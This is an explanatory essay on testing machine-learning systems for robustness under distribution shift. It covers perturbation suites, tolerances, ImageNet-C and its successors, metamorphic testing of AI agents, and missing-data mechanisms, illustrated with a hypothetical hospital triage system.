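# Robustness testing of AI decisions under distribution shift: perturbation suites and the tolerance for lost performance

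## What it means to say that an AI system is robust

An AI system is robust, in the everyday sense, if it keeps deciding well when conditions change. Most such systems are built with machine learning. A training procedure fits a model to examples whose right answers are already known, called training data, rather than a person writing the decision rule by hand. A spam filter learns from emails that readers have marked as spam or legitimate, and a clinical prediction model learns from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. Developers hold back other examples as test data and count how often the finished model gets them right.

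That count is used to forecast performance on new cases. A filter that sorts 95% of the held-back emails correctly should do about as well on next month's emails, provided that they come from the same source. Statisticians express this condition as the i.i.d. assumption (for "independent and identically distributed"), which holds that training data, test data and future cases are all drawn independently from one distribution. A distribution here means the relative frequency of every possible case together with its right answer. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, think that the assumption fails in most applications, because a training set is finite and limited by budget while real-world data is varied and practically endless. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data its developers trained and validated it on.

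### How data shifts

The joint distribution P(X, Y) of the inputs X and the outcome Y can be factored in two ways. The first is P(X)P(Y|X), where P(X) is the mix of inputs and P(Y|X) is the chance of each outcome given the input. The second is P(Y)P(X|Y), where P(Y) is the frequency of each outcome and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs for each outcome. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by which of these factors changes.

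In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. This can happen when a model trained on younger patients is used on older ones. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and then applied to drawings of dogs.

In a label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes, but each outcome looks the same as before. For example, a disease may be more common at one hospital than at another but cause identical symptoms. Such a shift can make a model's alarms less reliable without lowering its accuracy. Suppose a model flags 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. If half the patients are sick, 90% of its alarms are right. If one patient in twenty is sick, the model still classifies 90% of all patients correctly, but only about a third of its alarms are right, because healthy patients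 outnumber sick ones nineteen to one.

In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on patients treated before there was a vaccine to predict COVID-19 deaths. Once most people had been vaccinated, a patient with the same age and scan had a lower risk of death, and the model would dangerously overestimate it.

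(The names are not settled. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* uses "label shift" for a change in P(Y) while P(X) stays the same. That can only happen if P(Y|X) has changed, so Butler and colleagues would file it under concept shift.)

Concept shift is the hardest of these to handle. According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), developers can often partly repair the other two, for instance by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new population. This works because something has stayed fixed. If P(Y|X) has changed, the model has learned a relation that no longer holds, and reweighting old examples may not recover the new one. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that works at the hospital where researchers built it but fails at a second one. Reweighting hardly helps because the two hospitals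 use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, and the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements. Butler and colleagues add that mixtures of several shifts are more common in health care than pure ones.

A shift does not always cause a loss of performance, but evidence of a shift is easily mistaken for evidence of a loss. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) followed a widely used sepsis warning system through the arrival of COVID-19. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first case, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. But Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy. The hospitals had cancelled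 elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports how much performance a sepsis model lost on later patients. The model was trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the earlier period, so its accuracy fell by eight percentage points.

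### The four parts of a robustness claim

Readers cannot tell from the word "robust" alone which of these problems a system can withstand. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) found eight senses of the word across 274 studies, including robustness to missing data, to wrong labels in the training set and to deliberate attack. Official definitions are no more precise. The US standards institute NIST, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the relevant article contains no metrics or thresholds.

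The philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote proposed a definition that closes the gap, and both Tamponi and colleagues and Ben Braiek and Khomh build on it. It has four parts:

1. The target is whatever should stay stable, usually some measure of performance.
2. The modifier is whatever changes, usually the input data.
3. The domain is the range of changes to the modifier that count.
4. The tolerance is how far the target may move.

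A target is robust to a modifier if no change in the modifier within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. A robustness claim is testable only if it specifies the target, modifier, domain and tolerance.

Without a stated performance target, people can disagree about whether a spam filter is robust. *Meta-learner-based frameworks for interpretable email spam detection* describes a filter that its developers trained on standard email collections and then ran, without retraining, on 1,000 phishing messages and 1,000 safe ones. It caught 89.7% of the phishing messages, but its accuracy over all 2,000 was 63.4%, which means it wrongly flagged about 630 of the safe ones. Someone who worries only about phishing might call the filter robust, but someone waiting for a job offer would not, because the filter could flag the offer.

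If a claim of robustness omits the modifier, meaning the kind of change involved, an email filter that copes with misspelt words may be mistaken for one that copes with new senders. *BadDomains* reports on a system for spotting phishing sites when criminals register their web domains. Between the original evaluation and the first deployment, the share of Polish (.pl) addresses on a warning list of such sites fell from 14.37% to 3.22%, and this drift strongly affected the system's results. Testing on misspelt emails would not have revealed that weakness. The claim also needs a domain, meaning the range of the change, because "robust to typos" could mean one typo per message or one per word. If the filter's accuracy then falls from 95% to 88%, whether it passes depends on the tolerance, meaning how much lost performance is acceptable.

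The claim "Our sepsis model is robust" doesn't specify whether the developers mean that it misses no more cases or that it raises no more false alarms. It also doesn't specify the modifier, which is the change the model should withstand. Butler and colleagues mention models that developers trained on body-mass figures measured in a clinic and that later received patients' own estimates. They also mention coma scores that vary with the person who does the scoring. A model might withstand the first change and fail on the second. The developers also need to state how much may change, such as one missing laboratory value or the whole panel, and how much lost performance is acceptable. Ben Braiek and Khomh, following Freiesleben and Grote, would allow a clinical model much less loss than a spam filter. Somebody could check the claim that accuracy falls by no more than 5 points when patients' own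 estimates of height and weight, wrong by up to 10%, replace measured ones.

The definition is also causal, because it concerns what happens to the target if somebody changes the modifier. The cleanest way to find out is to rerun the system on the same cases with one thing changed. A comparison of two hospitals is weaker evidence about any single modifier, since patients, equipment and staff all differ at once. Such simultaneous differences misled the investigators in the sepsis story.

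### Generalisation and uncertainty

Generalisation in the ordinary sense means good performance on new cases from the same distribution. It differs from robustness, although NIST treats "robustness" and "generalizability" as synonyms. A coin toss is right on half of all yes-or-no cases in the clean condition and on half under any change of input, so it loses no performance, but it is useless for making decisions. Ben Braiek and Khomh therefore treat ordinary generalisation as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since a model must be good at something before it makes sense to ask whether it stays good. Some researchers extend "generalisation" to cover data from other distributions. Ben Braiek and Khomh object that this leaves open which distributions they mean (the domain) and how much of the original performance has to survive (the tolerance).

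Uncertainty estimation attaches a degree of confidence to a prediction. It complements robustness because a system that reports low confidence on a strange case can hand that case to a person. Unlike a robustness claim, however, it weighs possibilities by how likely they are. Suppose a fault in the data feed lowers a system's accuracy by thirty points on one day in a thousand, and the system loses one point on all other days. The expected loss is barely more than one point, but if the tolerance is five points and the domain includes the fault, the system is not robust. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) formally defines an object as non-robust if even a single value of the uncertain factor pushes the loss past the threshold. Anyone who thinks a weakness is too rare to matter can exclude it from the domain, but must do so openly.

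### The test as a formula

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI system that reads patients' records and flags some patients for urgent review. Clinicians have labelled the right decision for 2,000 test cases. In the clean condition, with the records unaltered, the system is right on 1,800 of them, or 90%. The hospital decides in advance to accept a loss of 5 percentage points in accuracy.

It then draws up a perturbation suite S, a fixed collection of specified changes to the records or their surroundings, and applies each perturbation p to the test cases. The system passes if

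for every perturbation p in S: Δ(p) = performance(clean) − performance(p) ≤ ε

where Δ(p) is the loss of performance and ε the tolerance. Here the target is accuracy, the modifier is the record with its surroundings, S stands for the domain, and ε is 5 points. The system has to be right on at least 1,700 of the 2,000 cases under each perturbation taken separately.

This is close to common usage. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) describes the central concern of such testing as whether performance stays within an acceptable tolerance under specified input changes. A draft ISO/IEC standard on neural networks (2025) contains nearly the same rule, which counts a system as robust if its performance drops by less than a threshold fixed beforehand when conditions change from expected to unexpected. Loss can also be measured in other ways, such as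 by the ratio of the two performances, but the difference is the easiest to read.

A weakness of this test is that gains cancel losses. Suppose a perturbation turns 160 of the hospital's right decisions wrong and 90 of its wrong decisions right. The system is now right on 1,730 cases, or 86.5%. The loss is 3.5 points, so the system passes, although 160 patients got a worse decision than before.

A variant of the test avoids this by looking at tasks one at a time. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, a paper on whether "general intelligence" can be defined exactly, includes it among the axioms: under every permitted perturbation, performance must fall by no more than ε on at least a share 1 − δ of tasks. The tester therefore accepts exceptions on up to a share δ of tasks. When each task is a single decision, either right or wrong, performance on it is 100 or 0, so any ε below 100 gives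 the same result, and a task breaks the limit exactly when a right decision turns wrong. In the hospital that happened in 160 of 2,000 cases, or 8%, so the system fails if δ is 5%. Since Δ equals the share of decisions that turn wrong minus the share that turn right, the variant is at least as strict as the basic formula when δ and ε are equal.

The ISO/IEC draft also includes a related criterion, a limit on the percentage of test instances that fail. Some tests of this kind check only whether the output changes when, for instance, neighbouring letters in a text are swapped, so they don't need labelled answers.

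### Why the suite must have limits

No useful system can be robust to every change in its input. If S contains every possible change, it includes the one that replaces every patient's record with the same record. The system can then be right no more often than if it gave every patient the same answer. For example, if 30% of the patients need urgent review, the best constant answer is right for 70% of them, so a system that was right for 90% loses at least 20 points. In general, a system that loses at most ε points under every possible change can beat the best constant answer by at most ε points, so if ε is small, the system does little better than one that ignores its input.

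Majumdar has a similar theorem, but it needs a correction. As printed, the share-of-tasks condition fails as soon as some permitted perturbation causes too large a loss on any positive share of tasks. That is right only if δ is zero; otherwise the share has to exceed δ. Majumdar's conclusion still holds after the correction: a robustness claim is incomplete until it specifies both the distribution of tasks and the family of perturbations. Majumdar also notes that if a guarantee covers the worst case over an open-ended set of tasks, anyone can add a task chosen because the system fails on it, and the worst case drops to the system's performance on that task.

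The ISO/IEC draft requires whoever runs the assessment to write down the intended domain of use and the unusual conditions that count. Its opening definition, that a robust system maintains its performance "under any circumstances", therefore cannot be meant literally.

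## How a perturbation suite is designed

A robustness test can reveal only the weaknesses that its suite triggers, so designers start from the conditions in which people will use the system. The hospital with the urgent-review system can find many of these in its logs. It might find that some weights in the records are patients' own estimates, and that one clinic's referral letters arrive with the text pasted in twice. Incident reports add rarer events, such as the week when a laboratory switched its blood glucose unit from mg/dL to mmol/L and every value came out eighteen times smaller. To identify problems that have not happened yet, safety engineers use a hazard analysis, in which they go through the system part by part, ask how each part could fail, and estimate the harm. The hospital's staff might notice in this way that a failed connection to the laboratory would leave whole groups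 of fields empty.

Each condition then becomes a transformation, a rule exact enough for a computer to apply to any record. For estimated weights, the rule could be to multiply the weight by 1 + e, where e is a random number between −0.1 and 0.1. The rule also has to update every value that depends on the weight, such as the body-mass index. Otherwise the record becomes inconsistent, and the test measures how the system handles an inconsistency that real estimates may never cause.

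Random rules need a fixed seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, so that a rerun produces the same altered records. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), a suite for AI models that answer questions about pictures, fixes a seed for every image. *Back to Source* (2026) also generates distorted images from a fixed seed, for the same reason.

### Setting the severities

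A weight can be wrong by 2% or by 30%, so the transformation needs stated severities, and the best source for them is measurement in the field. The hospital could weigh 500 patients who have just estimated their own weight. Suppose half of the estimates are less than 3% out, 90% are less than 8% out and 99% are less than 15% out. Then 3%, 8% and 15% make natural severities, and everybody can see what a pass at 8% is worth, because nine patients in ten make a smaller error than that. (This assumes that smaller errors do less harm. The hospital can check by testing them too.)

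Severities that designers set by eye aren't comparable across perturbations. Saxena and colleagues applied 42 kinds of distortion at three severities each, plus seven on-or-off changes such as turning the picture upside down, for 133 settings in total. Averaged over nine models, low-severity "glass blur", which shuffles neighbouring pixels, lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, while a high-severity reduction in brightness lowered it by 1.6. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average model would fail on the low-severity blur but pass on the high-severity darkening. A system that withstands the strong version of one perturbation therefore still has to be tested on the mild version of another.

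Where field measurements don't exist, human performance can provide a common scale for the severity of different distortions. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* compares 31 models with people who sorted distorted images into 16 categories in a laboratory, at several severities of each distortion. If a level of noise and a level of blur reduce people's accuracy by the same amount, they are equally hard for people, though not necessarily equally common in use.

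### Checking that the right answer is unchanged

The test compares decisions on altered records with the original labels, which is valid only if those labels are still correct. Suppose a perturbation changes the correct decision in 6% of cases and nobody notices. A system that decides every case correctly before and after the change would appear to lose 6 percentage points of accuracy and fail a 5-point tolerance.

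To check whether a perturbation preserves the correct label, clinicians who have seen neither the original labels nor the system's output judge a random sample of altered records, mixed with unaltered ones. The unaltered records provide a baseline, because clinicians disagree about those too. If the clinicians reproduce the original label for 94% of the unaltered records and 93% of the altered ones, the perturbation can stay. If they reproduce it for only 80% of the altered records, the alteration may have turned an urgent case into a routine one, which needs a new label. Or it may have removed information needed to decide, in which case even the best system would perform somewhat worse. Allowing clinicians to answer "cannot tell" makes it possible to distinguish the two.

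Results in *VLM-RobustBench* show why this step matters. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores on MMBench, a set of questions mainly about what is visible, more than 39 of the 42 distortions did at high severity. Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points there but by only 1.4 points on MMMU-Pro, which depends more on reasoning. Saxena and colleagues infer that the models rely on the usual orientation of things and that perception depends on absolute colour. They may well be right, but if a question asks which object is on top, or what colour a car is, the right answer changes with the picture. They scored the models against the original answers, so some of the measured loss could come from models that described the altered picture correctly.

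The opposite mistake is to alter something that the answers hardly depend on. Saxena and colleagues check for this by also asking the questions without the pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with the pictures and 42.0% without them, so distorting the pictures could lower its score considerably. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% on MMMU-Pro with the pictures and 24.4% without, so a small loss on that test is weak evidence of how well the model handles distorted pictures.

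Designers can also go too far in choosing sensitive cases. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds its test set, BENCH-C, from images on which distortion affects models' predictions. This suits the paper's purpose of studying how predictions change, but a loss measured on such images is not an estimate of the loss on ordinary ones.

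### Combining, hiding and freezing

Real faults often occur together, but there are too many combinations to test them all. The 42 distortions in *VLM-RobustBench*, at three severities each, give 7,749 pairs of different distortions. It makes sense to combine perturbations that share a cause, such as missing results and delayed notes after a network failure, and to combine a perturbation with the loss of whatever would help the system cope with it. For example, a glucose value in the wrong unit does little harm if another blood test gives the same information, but may do a lot if that test is missing.

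The hospital should then keep some perturbations from the system's developers. If they know the whole suite, they can train the system on exactly those changes, and the test no longer indicates how it copes with anything else. Finally, the hospital writes down the transformations, severities, seeds and tolerance, and freezes them before anybody sees a result. Otherwise it becomes tempting to decide, after a failure on the glucose records, that such mix-ups are too unrealistic to count. New perturbations can go into the next version of the suite. (Adversarial inputs need a different arrangement, since the tester has to search for them against the particular system. Here the hospital can freeze the search procedure.)

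### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known suite of this kind, partly to prevent researchers from changing the criteria for success or reporting only favourable results. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. ImageNet-C distorts its validation images in 15 ways, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each distortion has five levels of severity, so the suite contains 75 perturbations.

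Hendrycks and Dietterich connected each distortion with a cause. Noise appears in low light, motion blur when the camera moves, and frost when ice forms on a lens. They also varied the distortions so that no two images have the same fog. They saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage.

The severity levels are harder to defend as a description of the conditions a model meets in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe them as running from "negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that reuses these images, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object the model is supposed to recognise. At least some distortions at that level therefore fail the check that the original label still applies.

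The score takes some care to read. Write E(f, s, c) for the percentage of images that classifier f gets wrong under distortion c at severity s. The corruption error for c is

CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] ÷ [E(AlexNet, 1, c) + … + E(AlexNet, 5, c)]

where AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012 that serves as the yardstick. The division makes distortions of different difficulty comparable, since fog hides more than a change in brightness does. The mean over all 15 distortions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

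ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, had an mCE of 76.7. Part of that advantage was already present on clean images, of which ResNet-50 got 23.9% wrong and AlexNet 43.5%. To measure only the accuracy lost to distortion, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a second score, the relative mCE. It subtracts each network's clean error from its error on distorted images, then divides the network's result by AlexNet's. ResNet-50 had a relative mCE of 105.0, so it lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet did. By the definition of robustness as limited loss, it was therefore slightly less robust, even though it classified distorted images more accurately.

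The two scores sometimes agree. DenseNet-121's error rate on clean images (25.6%) was higher than ResNet-50's, but its mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8) were both lower.

Neither score can replace testing each distortion against a tolerance, because both scores are averages and can hide a severe failure under one distortion. A network that loses 2 points under each of fourteen distortions and 30 under the fifteenth has an average loss of 3.9 points, which is within a tolerance of 5.

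### Overfitting to a suite

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 test distortions, and supplied four others for use during development. But many researchers improve robustness through data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training set. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes this as a dominant approach. As a precaution, researchers usually left the 15 test distortions out of the training set.

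Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that this precaution is too weak. They trained networks on altered images, none of which had motion blur added, and then tested the networks on motion blur. Geometric changes, such as shifting the image, improved performance greatly, while colour changes did not improve it. This is because the training method overlays several altered copies of an image, and overlaid shifted copies look like a blur.

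One study measured how closely the alterations used in training resemble the distortions in the test suite. It recorded how each alteration and distortion changed the internal features of a trained network. The distance between a training method and a distortion is the gap between the distortion's average effect and the effect of the most similar alteration the method produced. Across 512 training methods, those with a smaller distance to a distortion tended to make fewer errors on it. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 distortions in a version of the suite for small images.

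If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on distortions that don't resemble the old ones. To make ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"), Mintun and colleagues built 30 new distortions and selected the ten least similar to ImageNet-C, while keeping the average difficulty for an ordinary network about the same. They fixed the selection method before seeing how the augmentation methods performed. The table gives the percentage of images that a ResNet-50 got wrong with each of three augmentation methods. AutoAugment applies learned combinations of alterations, AugMix blends several altered copies of an image, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches.

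| Augmentation method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |

On ImageNet-C, AugMix and Patch Gaussian look equally good. On the new suite's unfamiliar distortions, AugMix keeps more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. The new suite isn't simply harder, since five other models, whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation, showed no consistent decline on it.

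Even these figures depend on which ten distortions were included. Mintun and colleagues calculated that without two of them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had almost no advantage over ordinary training. They conclude that types of distortion, like data, should be split into one set for development and a dissimilar set for the final test. The four extra distortions in ImageNet-C can't serve as the final test set because they are too similar to the other 15.

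For the hospital, the hidden perturbations must therefore be of a different kind from the ones the developers know. If the developers have trained the system on weights that are off by 10%, a hidden test with weights off by 12% adds very little.

ImageNet-C̄ is still difficult for small models. In *Later Is Better* (2026), two small vision transformers, a common type of image model, classified only 47% to 51% of its images correctly at the highest severity. On ImageNet-3DCC, a suite with twelve other distortions, they classified 41% to 43% correctly.

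### Training data from the web and LAION-C

Mintun and colleagues worried about researchers adding training images that are suspiciously similar to the test images, but training data from the web may already contain them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a very large collection of web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C distortions and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed pictures. A model trained on such a collection has already been trained on most of the suite's distortions. *DINOv3* (2025), the technical report on an image model from Meta, still includes ImageNet-C among its tests and reports the best result in its comparison. For a model trained on web-scale data, such a result doesn't show whether the model can cope with new distortions or has only learned to handle those in its training data.

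Li and colleagues responded with LAION-C, a test set built from six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, another covers it with small patches from other images ("stickers"), and a third redraws it in short vertical lines. LAION-C applies each distortion at five severities to 273 images in each of 16 broad categories, which makes about 131,000 test images.

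Some perturbation suites use severities that take accuracy from nearly perfect down to the level of guessing, either for people or for a standard vision model. This range is useful for ranking models, because any two models will differ at some level. It works poorly for a pass-or-fail test, because a system reduced to guessing at the top severity will fail any useful tolerance, and that failure doesn't show how the system will perform in the conditions it will meet.

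Some of the difficult images might be impossible to classify. To check, Li and colleagues further trained a large vision transformer on about 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so most of the images still contained enough information. The exception was the strongest level of stickers, which cover about 92% of the object. There, even the retrained model was right only about 14% of the time, against 6% for guessing. Li and colleagues suspect that models that succeed on such images use the background, so the check shows that an image still contains clues to the answer, but not that the object is still recognisable.

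LAION-C also reports results for 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds in a laboratory. The best person was right on 55.2% of the images and the average person on 47.0%. The best model, EVA-G, reached 67.5%. The general-purpose chat models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 54.1% and 50.2%, and one version of the older ResNet-50 reached 19.9%. Before retraining, the vision transformer from the retraining experiment averaged 57.3% on LAION-C, 42.5 points below its 99.8% on undistorted images in the same 16 categories.

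GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to today's best models. The models in *VLM-RobustBench* are more recent, though smaller than the leading commercial ones. Nine of them answered 85% to 91% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean pictures, and each lost 26 to 34 percentage points under the worst of the 133 settings. The largest losses came from stretching the picture and changing its resolution.

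### Metamorphic relations and AI agents

All these suites need labelled answers. Metamorphic testing, which software engineers devised for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance, needs only a metamorphic relation, a rule for how a known change to the input must affect the output. If the hospital converts a glucose value to another unit and updates the unit label, the decision must stay the same. If it lowers the blood pressure in a patient's record from normal to dangerous, a patient who was flagged before must still be flagged. The hospital can check both relations on thousands of records that no clinician has labelled. But a system that never flags anybody satisfies both, so metamorphic tests can only supplement a measurement of accuracy.

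*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on a certain date for a customer called Bob. The database lists two flights, priced at 500 and 300. However the request is worded, the database must end up with a confirmed booking for Bob on the cheaper flight. The agent's steps and the wording of its reply may vary, because a program checks only the database.

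Designers still need to check that each change leaves the correct label the same. For example, one of Gupta's changes replaces a date with an expression such as "tomorrow", which preserves the task only if the agent knows today's date.

Gupta assigns a weight to each kind of change and defines a request's perturbation level, ε, as the sum of the weights of all the changes applied to it. This ε is unrelated to the tolerance. The light level (0.1) includes synonym swaps, rewritten dates and reordered conditions. The medium level (0.2) adds irrelevant details, mid-task corrections and paraphrases.

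The idea is attractive because one number describes a whole mixture of changes, but the execution is loose. Gupta doesn't publish the individual weights. The formal definition puts paraphrases and corrections at a heavy level of 0.3, which Gupta left for future work, but the experiments include them at 0.2. Using a sum also assumes that the combined severity of two changes equals the total of their separate severities, and nobody tested that.

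The suite also disturbs the agent's surroundings by making some tool calls fail. Gupta takes this approach from "chaos engineering", a practice begun at Netflix of deliberately breaking parts of a running service to see whether it survives. At the medium setting, 17.5% of calls go wrong. Some time out or are rejected by a rate limit, which caps the number of requests a service accepts. Others return data that is truncated, in a changed format or out of date. Outdated data raises the labelling problem again, because an agent that receives yesterday's prices may be unable to find today's cheapest flight.

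Gupta ran Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at the medium perturbation level, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Both models would fail if the tolerance were a loss of 5 percentage points.

However, half of the "unperturbed" baseline runs must have contained tool faults, because Gemini's percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes in 160 runs, and the design included only 80 runs without tool faults at each level. The drop of 8.8 points is therefore the effect of rewording averaged over working and faulty tools.

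A further experiment tested faults separately and in a mixture. The success rate was 98.8% with timeouts, 97.5% with truncated data, 96.3% with the mixture and 93.8% with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage. But each condition had only 80 runs, all drawn from the same 20 tasks, and the agent succeeded in just two fewer runs with rate limits than with the mixture. That is too little evidence to justify redesigning an agent. The method is the more useful part of *ReliabilityBench*, and a team could apply it to newer models and a few hundred tasks of its own.

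### Coverage

A suite supports claims only about the changes it contains. ImageNet-C's 75 perturbations include no rotations, shifts or objects partly hidden behind others, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) pointed out. Hendrycks and Dietterich put small rotations and shifts into a companion suite, ImageNet-P. The ranking of models can also change with the suite. Li and colleagues ranked 40 models on ImageNet-C and on LAION-C and found a Kendall correlation of 0.66 between the two rankings. If there are no ties, about one pair of models in six switches order between the two suites.

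Studies of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, support the same conclusion. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five things that can change: the starting situation, what the agent observes, how its actions are carried out, how the environment responds, and the reward. In published benchmarks and in their own experiments, the best method depended on which of these had changed. None of the studies they selected had tested a change in what the agent observes or in how its actions are carried out, although researchers often describe such methods as robust to "distributional shift" in general.

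Large failures can also be rare enough for a small suite to miss. Two of the nine models in *VLM-RobustBench* lost more than a tenth of their clean accuracy on MMBench in only five of the 133 settings. A tester who picked ten settings at random would miss all five about two times in three, and would report that the model was robust. This is the best argument for starting from logs and hazards, so that testing focuses on the changes that matter in use.

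The hospital should therefore publish the scope of its test with the result. It might say that accuracy fell by no more than 5 points under each of 14 listed perturbations, at severities up to the 99th percentile of errors in its own records, and that the suite included no records from other hospitals and no deliberate manipulation. The test does not establish whether a pass on artificial changes predicts performance under natural ones.

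Ready-made software offers limited help with coverage. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* examined 28 such tools on GitHub and found that most deal only with deliberate attacks. Of the attacks they support, 89% are evasion attacks, in which someone alters the input to a trained model. A hospital that wants to test the effects of estimated weights and duplicated letters will probably have to write its own transformations.

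Many of the tools are also no longer under development. On 21 January 2026, five of the 28 had received a change to their main code within the past 180 days, 22 had not, and the owner of one had archived it. The inactive tools included CleverHans, despite its more than 6,400 "stars" from GitHub users. An inactive tool may still work well, but it may not run with current machine-learning software or include recent attacks. The study recommends that records of a robustness test state the exact version of the tool and of the software it depends on. Without those details, someone who repeats the test on a later version of the system cannot be sure that only the system has changed.

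## Missing data

Deleting a value from a record is the easiest perturbation to program. But values in real records are often missing for reasons related to the patient, so a test that deletes the wrong values can make a fragile system look safe.

### Why values are missing

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms of missing data by what the probability of a value being missing depends on. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions.

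A value is *missing completely at random* if the chance that it is missing doesn't depend on anything about the patient. For example, if a technician at the hospital with the urgent-review system drops a rack of blood samples, the patients who lose their results are no different from the rest.

A value is *missing at random* if the chance that it is missing depends only on data the record contains. Suppose doctors order a lactate test, which helps to detect sepsis, for most patients over 65 but few younger ones. Lactate values will then be missing more often for younger patients, but among patients of the same age, whether the value is missing does not depend on the lactate level.

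A value is *missing not at random* if the chance that it is missing depends on the value itself. Suppose a bedside glucose meter transmits a blank whenever a reading is above 33 mmol/L. The patients without a reading are then the ones with dangerously high glucose. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a study of a dementia risk score, describes a common clinical version in which doctors order a test when they suspect a disease, so whether a result exists depends on the condition that the test would reveal.

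A test that deletes values at random imitates only accidental loss, such as a dropped rack of samples. If a tester deletes 1% of glucose readings at random, nearly all of them are ordinary, so a system that fills each gap with the average does little harm. If the meter instead blanks out the highest 1%, the same share is missing, but the system replaces these dangerously high readings with normal ones. Testers can also delete only recorded values, so the test doesn't measure how a missing result affects patients for whom no doctor ordered the measurement.

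A suite can imitate the other mechanisms if its deletions depend on the patient. Tsvetanova and colleagues simulated patients with two predictors, X₁ and X₂, and an outcome Y, and kept each value of X₁ with probability

P(kept) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃Y))]

where β₀ sets the overall share of gaps. If the other three coefficients are zero, the gaps are completely random. A β₂ of 0.5 makes them depend on X₂, which is never missing, and a β₁ of 0.5 makes them depend on X₁ itself. The last coefficient, β₃, links the gaps to the outcome. Researchers can correct for that link in old data, where they know what happened to each patient, but a system at the bedside cannot.

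Nobody can estimate β₁ from the records alone, because that requires the missing values. The hospital could obtain them by sending a blood sample to the laboratory whenever the bedside meter transmits a blank. Where that is impossible, it can try several plausible mechanisms for why values are missing. MissBench, a benchmark from *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025), applies 11 patterns of missing values to 42 real datasets, and in nine of the patterns the values are missing not at random.

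### Missingness shift

A system may cope well with the gaps in its training data but fail when the pattern of gaps changes. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) defines a missingness shift as a change in the mechanism that hides values, while the true inputs and outcomes keep the same joint distribution. For example, the patients may be the same as before while different values are missing from their records.

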